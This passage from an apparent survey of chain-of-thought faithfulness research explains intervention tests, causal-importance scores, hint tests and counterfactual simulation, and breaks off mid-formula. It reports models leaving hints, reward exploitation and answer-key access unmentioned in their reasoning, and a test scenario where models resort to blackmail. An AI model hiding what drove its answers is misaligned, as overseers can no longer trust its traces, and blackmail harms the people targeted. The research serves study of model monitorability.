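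Judging a trace as the model writes it is even harder than judging a complete one. When the physics judges saw one step at a time, with the later steps and the reference answer hidden, their average balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 for complete traces, and they located 19.6% of first errors, compared with 26.1%. Part of the difference is because a judge that decides separately at every step has more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge's score on complete traces therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it would work as a live monitor.

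## Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A judge that reads only the question and the trace has to give traces A and D the same score, although the model calculated the answer in A and copied it in D. To tell such cases apart, researchers change the trace or the model and check whether the answer changes. If no change to the trace affects the answer, the trace probably played little part in producing it. Hint tests, covered in the next section, change the question instead, and ERASER's deletion scores remove words from the input.

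### Five interventions

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later studies build on. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) added a test that alters the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

| Test | Change | Measurement | Result that suggests unfaithfulness |
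|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace short and make the model answer | How often the answer matches the original | It matches even after an early cut |
| Adding mistakes | Put a mistake in one step and let the model continue from there | How often the answer matches the original | It usually still matches |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the trace and let the model continue | Accuracy | Accuracy falls, so the wording carried hidden information |
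| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | Accuracy | Accuracy rises above its level with no trace, so the model gains from computation it doesn't write down |
| Unlearning | Train the model to lose the content of one step | Whether its answer without a trace changes | The answer survives the loss of every step |

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its traces averaged four sentences. For early answering, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, and also removed it completely. They then plotted the share of answers that matched those given with the full trace against the share of the trace that remained. The area above this curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows with the model's dependence on the trace. It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only 0.02 for a set of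 easy science questions.

The mistake test ranked the tasks in almost the same order. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Rewording the traces hardly affected accuracy, and using dots in place of a trace never raised it. For this model, at least, the benefit of a trace came neither from information hidden in its exact wording nor from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

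A model can also depend on its traces without benefiting much from them, because traces can change many answers for the worse as well as for the better. On the logic test LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model depended on them more than it did on any other task except AQuA.

### Erasing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. If the sentence said that metals conduct electricity, the model may still know this and use it. Tutek and colleagues therefore try to remove the knowledge itself:

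1. The model answers a question with a trace and again without one. They keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They train a copy of the model to make one sentence of the trace less probable, targeting only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers.
3. They ask this copy for an answer without a trace.
4. They repeat the process for each sentence, starting from the original model.

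A reasoning trace counts as faithful if erasing any one sentence changes the answer. A graded version of the score measures how much erasing each sentence lowers the probability of the original answer.

Erasing a sentence could change a model's answers by damaging the model more generally, so Tutek and colleagues also tested the altered copies on other questions. Depending on the model and dataset, 95% to 99.5% of answers to unrelated questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and scores on a general exam barely changed. The erasure was partial, lowering the target sentence's probability by 19% to 72% on average.

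Across four small models and four datasets, between 22% and 71% of traces counted as faithful. The rate was higher than under the mistake test in 12 of the 16 combinations, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness. However, some answers may have changed only because the model was trained not to state them. In the paper's illustrated example, one of the influential sentences states the answer, and training a model not to write that sentence will also make it less likely to give that answer.

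An unchanged answer is hard to interpret too. The erasure may have failed, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the trace may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound, which is reasonable if the changes they found were genuine.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same test, again restricted to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. Early answering with the whole trace removed would therefore classify every one of these traces as unnecessary. They can still count as faithful under the unlearning test, because it measures whether the model relies on the knowledge that a trace expresses, not whether it needs the written words.

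Participants' ratings of how well individual steps supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the graded unlearning score. The steps people found plausible were therefore not reliably the ones that the unlearning test measured as faithful.

### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what this training does to traces. Their first score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), refines early answering by tracking the probability of the model's answer instead of only whether the answer changes:

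CIR = [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] ÷ T

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer when it sees only the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − [H(p) + H(q)] ÷ 2

The uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x is H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). JS is 0 when p and q are equal, and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

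Suppose an evaluator cuts a trace at four points. The answer's probability is 0.25 at the first two cuts, and 0.95 at the last two and after the full trace. The average of 0.25 and 0.95 is 0.6, so the divergence at each of the first two cuts is H(0.6) − [H(0.25) + H(0.95)] ÷ 2 = 0.971 − (0.811 + 0.286) ÷ 2, or about 0.42 bits. The divergence at each of the last two cuts is 0. CIR is the average over the four cuts, (0.42 + 0.42 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.21.

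CIR depends on both how much the trace changes the answer's probability and when the answer becomes likely. If the model in this example spent four more cuts checking its answer, with the probability still at 0.95, CIR would halve to about 0.11. If it spent four more cuts at 0.25 before making any progress, CIR would rise to 0.32. The score therefore falls when the model checks its answer and rises when it delays progress, which matters if a developer trains a model to maximise it.

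### Sufficiency of Reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether a trace is complete enough for someone else to follow. They remove the answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, answer twice, once given the question and the trace, and once given only the trace. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

With its answer removed, trace A ends in "20 − 12 =", so GPT-4o-mini should output £8 either way and A should score 1. Trace B ends in "20 − 14 =", which gives £6 by itself, but a model that is also given the question may well output £8, in which case B scores 0. Trace D scores the same as A, because SR doesn't measure whether the original model used the trace.

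A trace can also get a perfect score by repeating the question, since GPT-4o-mini can then solve the problem on its own. A stricter version of SR first removes paraphrases of the question from the trace.

### What training on answers does to the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, rewarding correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting those traces short made little difference to the answer. The training therefore doesn't guarantee useful traces, but the results don't show that it generally makes them worse, since each score held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

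In geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them. In problems about rearranging a matrix, its accuracy improved while its traces shrank to vague plans.

To check whether the model needed its traces, the researchers trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the direct-answer copy. On the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the best evidence that the scores measure something real, because it doesn't involve cutting or editing any traces.

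They also tested two remedies. One was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, on example traces by OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers. They tried this on eight tasks where both scores had been close to 0. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

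The other remedy needs no examples. It adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = answer score + weight × CIR (or SR)

Rewarding either score generally also raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. SR's gains remained under the stricter version, so the model had not just learned to repeat the question. But the extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly do, because it supplies no new information about how to solve them.

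### When the answer stays the same

A current model could answer the question about Maya's pens without writing out any reasoning. Cutting trace A short would then leave the answer at £8, and early answering would give the same result for A as for D. Low dependence may therefore mean only that the problem was easy for the model. Lanham and colleagues found signs of this in 2023. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, dependence fell as the sums got easier.

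Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty more closely. They took reasoning traces in which the small model Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model followed the altered step to a wrong answer more often on datasets where its original accuracy was lower.

| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Altered traces that led to a wrong answer (%) |
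|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied hard tasks) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

This comparison mixes difficulty with the kind of alteration, since the researchers changed numbers or operations in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two. To separate the two, they also altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of these traces led to a wrong answer. False statements inserted in GSM8K traces did so only 6.5% of the time, so difficulty matters more than the kind of mistake. Difficulty also depends on the model, so a stronger model may show less dependence on the same trace without reporting its reasoning less accurately.

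The answer can also stay the same because the model corrects the mistake. If it writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", it is using its trace, but the mistake test counts the unchanged answer as evidence that it did not use the trace. Jia and Mu used a language model as a judge to separate such corrections from cases where the original model continued without mentioning the mistake. Among traces that still reached the right answer, the share judged not to mention the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. The distinction matters more for models trained to reason, which often check their work. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces followed fewer of the inserted mistakes than Gemma did.

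Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace written after the model had settled on an answer can still describe faithfully how the model reached it. For example, a model might have multiplied 4 by 3 and subtracted the result from 20 internally before writing trace A.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) excludes easy questions, which the model answers correctly without a reasoning trace. It also requires the full trace to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. The remaining traces must have made a difference, so cutting them short can show where the answer settles. But because of this filtering, the test can't show how often models write traces they don't need.

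### When the answer changes

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because an edited trace is unusual input for the model. CIR cuts the trace after every token, often mid-sentence, and then forces the model to answer. The interruption itself may cause some of the change in the answer.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *CRoS*. Cutting a trace removes information and inserting a mistake adds false information, so these tests may measure how sensitive the model is to the altered content. *CRoS* instead keeps every step and shuffles the order. The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original trace, minus the same average after shuffled versions.

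Shuffling can miss reasoning that the model relies on. If a trace lists the prices of five items and then adds them up, changing the order of the list should hardly affect the answer, even if the model uses every price. The score also comes from a frozen copy of the model made before training, so it doesn't directly measure how much the trained model depends on its trace.

Yu, Chen and colleagues then used each score as an extra reward while training Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, and tested the results on 500 problems of five other kinds. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 41.8%. Adding CIR lowered this to 34.2%, below the model's 37.0% before training. Adding SR gave 43.8%, and adding the shuffling score gave 46.8%. The difference between SR and the shuffling score is only 15 problems, much smaller than the drop with CIR. They also report that the older scores led to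 less informative traces and less self-correction, which is consistent with CIR penalizing checking. A CIR reward may therefore preserve accuracy on the tasks used in training, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found, but reduce it on other tasks.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid artificial text by having the model rewrite the rest of a trace many times from a chosen point. They can then select the versions with a certain property and see what the model decides in them. In decision-making tasks, inserting edited text had small and unstable effects compared with this method. Deleting a step can also give misleading results because the model may write the same thing again later.

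A changed answer is easier to interpret when the new answer has been predicted in advance. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a problem and uses a program to calculate what the answer should become. It also makes a separate placebo edit, which preserves the meaning and so should not change the answer. The same approach would suit trace A, where changing 12 to 13 should change the answer to £7, and rewording "20 − 12 = 8" as "take 12 from 20 to get 8" should leave it at £8. A model that was merely confused by edited text would be unlikely to pass both tests.

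Passing these tests doesn't make a reasoning step valid. The mistake test counts the model in the television example as faithful because its answer followed from the 20% figure, even though that answer was wrong.

### Dependence that follows the argument

The tests so far measure how much the answer depends on the trace. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* instead examines whether the model, in producing each step, depends on the same earlier steps as the written argument does. Its graph, described earlier, links each step to the earlier steps needed to derive it. The method compares the model's probabilities for a step when it sees the question alone, the question with those supporting steps, and the question with everything written so far. This separates dependence on the supporting steps from dependence on other earlier text. The method also separates steps that lead to the answer from steps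 that don't, such as those in an abandoned approach.

The table gives an invented example, in bits.

| Source of the dependence | Steps on the path, including the answer | Steps off the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting steps | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Other earlier text | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Unfaithfulness is the share of dependence that comes from other earlier text, here 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Inefficiency is the share that belongs to steps off the path, here 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. A long trace can be efficient if the model depends little on earlier text when it writes the extra steps.

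To test the unfaithfulness score, the researchers told a model that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH, a set of competition problems, unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% for the final answer but did not rise for the whole trace. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole trace rose from 17.7% to 18.9%. It rose more, from 26.0% to 32.8%, on a set of questions that combine several facts. Telling the model to avoid unnecessary reasoning reduced its inefficiency on MATH from 35.6% to 17.7%.

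The scores moved in the expected direction, but they can miss the simplest kind of unfaithfulness. They measure only dependence on earlier steps, beyond any dependence on the question. If a note in the prompt already determines the answer, as in trace D, the answer doesn't depend on any step, so it adds almost nothing to either row of the table. A trace that the model ignored completely could therefore get a good overall score.

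Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right, but higher unfaithfulness for the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Removing the inefficient steps and having the model answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Training for efficiency worked better than training for faithfulness. On MATH, a small model trained on its own correct solutions had an inefficiency of 16.8%. Removing off-path steps from those solutions before training lowered this to 10.0%. A training objective aimed at faithfulness lowered unfaithfulness only from 19.8% to 19.7%. Combining the two methods lowered unfaithfulness to 18.3%, still above the model's 17.3% before any of this training.

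### Whether the tests agree

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary trace, so researchers have no correct answer to check these tests against, but they can check whether a model that improves on one test also improves on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a framework called FaithMATE. A model writes several traces for each question, one test scores them, and training makes the model favour traces like the highest-scoring one. The researchers then apply the other tests to the trained model. They used three small models, two datasets and two training methods.

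Scores on tests of the text and tests of the weights mostly improved together. Training to improve a text test score raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training to improve the unlearning score raised text test scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and in 23 of 25 on LogiQA.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable target. The counts give little support for this, since they are 83% in one direction and 85% in the other, and the LogiQA figure leaves out one model under one training method. The conclusion is better supported by the greater variation in results when training for text tests. On OpenBookQA, training for the filler test raised the unlearning score by 0.040, while training for the mistake test raised it by 0.010.

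The text tests agreed less well. Training for one of the four 2023 tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the tests were unrelated, we might expect improvement about half the time. Training for the mistake test made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model scores higher on the mistake test by changing its answer when the text changes, and higher on the paraphrasing test by keeping the same answer. A model that becomes more sensitive to any edit will therefore do better on the first and worse on the second.

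Tests with similar names can also measure different things. In FaithMATE, a trace does well on the filler test if replacing it with dots makes the original answer less likely. Lanham and colleagues used the same replacement to test whether dots improved accuracy. A claim that a method "improves faithfulness" therefore needs to specify the test and how it was scored. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either measures faithfulness.

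### Whether validity or dependence matters more

Nwadike and colleagues argue that validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. Most problems have many possible solutions, and accuracy can't distinguish a model that constructs correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. Checking the steps can distinguish them, often mechanically with a tool such as a calculator or proof checker. They regard faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and don't think imperfect faithfulness makes traces useless for evaluation.

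Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues hold that a reader can learn how a model solved a problem from its trace only if the trace is clear enough to check and the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu likewise argue that monitoring a trace is informative only if the trace affects what the model does.

Nwadike and colleagues have the better case for claims about ability. If a model writes a complete and correct proof of something new, and had not memorised it, the model has shown that it can produce such a proof. A mathematician can use the proof without knowing what happened inside the model.

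An invalid trace doesn't show that a model did no useful reasoning internally. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on synthetic school mathematics after swapping the traces between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. The same study found that models can learn from their training data to write coherent traces without working out the reasoning, so a coherent trace is weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked its steps.

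A reasoning trace can be valid without showing why the model acted as it did. Macar and colleagues studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the traces had little causal effect on that decision. A developer who concluded from those sentences that self-preservation was the motive, and trained the model to care less about its survival, might not reduce the blackmail.

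## Testing whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Editing a trace can show whether the answer depends on it. In a hint test, the evaluator instead edits the question, adding a cue that changes the model's answer, and then checks whether the trace mentions the cue. Because the evaluator chose the cue, they know at least one thing that a complete trace should mention.

### The procedure

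Trace D, whose answer came from a note in the prompt, is the simplest case. But the note gave the right answer, £8, which the model might well have reached without it, so comparing answers would reveal nothing. A hint test therefore points to a wrong answer:

1. The model answers the question about Maya's change without a note. Suppose it says £8.
2. It answers again, this time with a note giving the answer as £9.
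3. If the answer moves to £9, the evaluator keeps the case. If the model still says £8, or gives some third answer, the evaluator drops it.
4. A person, a program or an LLM judge decides whether the second trace acknowledges the note.

The result is a proportion:

acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that moved to the hint

If a hint changes 300 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 90 of those cases, the rate is 30%. Many papers call this the faithfulness rate, although it covers only one influence on the answer.

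Models sometimes change their answers by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models switched 1% to 5% of their answers without any cue, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when a cue was present. When the cue is weak, chance could therefore account for a sizeable minority of the switches, or half in the worst case. The cue didn't cause those switches, so there is no influence for the reasoning to mention.

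### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models tasks from BIG-Bench Hard along with cues, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Models like GPT-3.5 changed their answers to fit the cue, then justified the new answers without mentioning the cue.

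Chua and Evans repeated the test on models trained to reason. When a prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence in 59% of the answers that changed, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. To count as an acknowledgement, the trace had to suggest that the model would otherwise have answered differently, so repeating the professor's opinion was not enough. R1's rate varied widely between cues. It was 34% for a long argument in favour of an option, 25% for a black square beside an option, and close to zero when a user asked "Are you sure?"

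Chua and Evans suspect that the way chat models are trained discourages them from acknowledging the cue. Developers often train these models with a reward model that scores the whole response, and it may treat an honest admission of the professor's influence as a made-up claim. When GPT-4o served as the reward model, it preferred traces that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because the developers' own reward models were not available.

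Later in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al.) tested models with six types of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models and 498 questions. Some hints were social, such as a professor's opinion (sycophancy) or a claim that the model had earlier chosen a certain option (consistency). Others presented the answer as metadata, as what an automatic grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

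In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and Young defined acknowledgement more broadly.

Young also searched for keywords in the traces and in the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, so the answer didn't need to mention the hint. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the final answer will miss most of these references.

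### Three classifiers, three rates

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young examined how much the rate depends on who or what decides that a trace acknowledges the hint. The study took the 10,276 answers from the twelve models that had moved to a text hint, and scored every trace with three classifiers:

- Keywords: a program looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint.
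- Keywords plus panel: the program accepts every trace that matches a pattern and sends the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The rate was 82.6%.
- Sonnet: Claude Sonnet 4 judges every trace by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The rate was 69.7%.

The table compares the last two by type of hint.

| Hint | Changed answers | Keywords plus panel (%) | Sonnet (%) | Kappa |
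|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |

On sycophancy hints, the gap between the two classifiers is 43.4 percentage points. They agreed on 56.5% of those traces, and chance alone would give about 54%, so kappa is only 0.06. In 883 cases only the keywords and panel found an acknowledgement, while in two cases only Sonnet did.

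The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with keywords plus panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two classifiers was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90).

Young attributes the disagreement to two different standards. Suppose a model writes in its trace that the professor chose B, then writes that its own analysis of the chemistry also led to B. The keyword program accepts the trace because it mentions the professor's choice. Sonnet rejects it because the trace presents the analysis as independent and gives no sign that the answer rested on the professor's opinion.

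The classifiers' design supports this explanation. The panel used the same prompt as Sonnet, but it judged only the traces that keyword matching had missed. For sycophancy hints, keyword matching had already accepted 96.8% of the traces, so the panel could hardly change the result. The 43-point gap therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between matching words and judging reasons.

Young considers both standards defensible, and the better choice depends on what the rate is used for. A mention is enough to alert someone monitoring the model that a professor's opinion may have influenced the answer. It doesn't explain the answer, and the trace above is arguably misleading, since the model had chosen another option before it saw the hint. Sonnet's standard comes closer to testing whether a trace reports why the answer changed. But nobody labelled these traces by hand, so the study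 can't show how accurately Sonnet applied it. In one example, Sonnet counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to hidden metadata, which seems generous.

Chen and colleagues' 39% is R1's overall rate across their six types of hint, as *Lie to Me* reports, and not its rate for sycophantic hints, as the study's opening says. R1's 74.8% and 94.8% under Young's two main classifiers are also overall rates. Those two can be compared directly because they come from the same traces, but the 39% also reflects different hints and perhaps a different version of the model.

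### Cues that arrive through tools

A model acting as an agent may find a cue in an email or file instead of in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about the user's preferences, such as political views, either at the end of the user's message or in the result of a later tool call. They scored whether the trace included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than looking for any mention of the preference.

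Every model stated this decision less often when the same text came back from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as browsing history, than when a summary gave the preference explicitly. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages.

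A low rate matters more for a model that often follows cues. Gema and colleagues therefore also report unverbalised adoption:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If a model follows the cue in 50% of cases and states the decision in 40% of those, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Averaged over the models, answers followed the cue 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides, so some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance. As in Young's study, the absolute rates and some of the rankings changed with the judge, but the main findings held with a second judge.

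### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A counterfactual test measures whether the trace helps a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes, so the trace doesn't have to mention anything in particular. Suppose the reader of trace D learns that the note now says £9. The trace contains only arithmetic, so the reader predicts £8, but the model answers £9. Trace A has the same words, but if its model received the same two notes and ignored both, the prediction of £8 would be correct. The test can therefore separate A from D, because it uses the model's behaviour as well as its trace.

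A reader can often guess the new answer from the old one, so the test needs a baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have five language models predict each answer with and without the explanation, and compute:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of the errors, so the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3. Misleading explanations give a negative gain.

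Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two features. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models. They scored explanations written for users, but reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces. A model's own explanations were more helpful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision rules.

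Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop working as models learn to ignore misleading hints, because evaluators will have too few changed answers to examine. The open models in *Lie to Me* had not reached that point. The most accurate of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, still switched to the answer suggested by a text hint 899 times, in about 36% of its runs with such hints.

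An explanation can state a rule that correctly predicts the model's behaviour on similar questions even if the model didn't use that rule. The result of a prediction test also depends on who makes the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models make predictions before and after they read the explanation.

### Training models to write predictive traces

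*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the counterfactual test into a training method. A model answers a question with a cue and again without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the trace and the answer, then predicts what the first model answered when the cue was absent. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed. Training then raises the probability of traces that allowed a correct prediction and lowers the probability of the others.

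The method rewards a trace for admitting that a cue changed the answer, and penalises it for claiming an influence that wasn't there. Hase and Potts measure both with the geometric mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly labels as uninfluenced. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the two. On one dataset, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%. With specificity at 97%, that would raise the G-mean from 34% to 92%. Across four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from changes in the reasoning traces.

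In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the trace mentioned the user's opinion, then gave moral grounds for the same answer without mentioning that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the trace contained an argument that eating the doughnut was wrong, followed by a statement that the model would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", so readers could see that it was deferring to the user as much as before.

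The improvement carried over to persuasive cues absent from training, but hardly to cues against an option, such as a code comment marking an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on persuasive cues, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against an option. When a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers became more predictable, not because the traces improved. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two kinds of changed question. The models seem to have learned to report a certain kind of influence rather than to explain themselves in general.

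### What a hint test cannot see

A hint test detects only the influence of the hint that the evaluator planted. A trace can mention the professor and omit everything else that shaped the answer, including biases that nobody thought to test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests that cut or edit traces, because evaluators must design each one for a particular task or shortcut. It proposes measuring how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the trace.

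The test also leaves out every case in which the answer stayed the same. A hint might make a model more confident in an answer it already preferred, or let it skip the calculation, as the note did in trace D. Leaving out these cases may matter. According to *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, tests that use only wrong hints overstate how often models acknowledge hints.

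Dropping unchanged answers also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B contributed 1,308 changed answers and MiniMax-M2.5 only 554. A model that resists most hints may be scored only on its most unusual cases, so a difference in acknowledgement rates between models can partly reflect the different questions.

### Whether omission is unfaithfulness

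Zaman and Srivastava make the most detailed case against hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a trace has to compress a lot of computation into a short text, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint when it changed the answer. But when they replaced these traces with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the answer did depend on some of the traces that omitted the hint.

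They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace, measuring each as a change in the probability of the hinted answer. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the original trace. For the indirect effect, they kept the original question but substituted the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability is 0.05 originally, 0.35 with only the hint added, and 0.45 with only the trace replaced, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

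With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on every dataset. The hint changed the argument, which changed the answer, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. When metadata gave the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger, as one would expect if the model copied the answer and justified it afterwards.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

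faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

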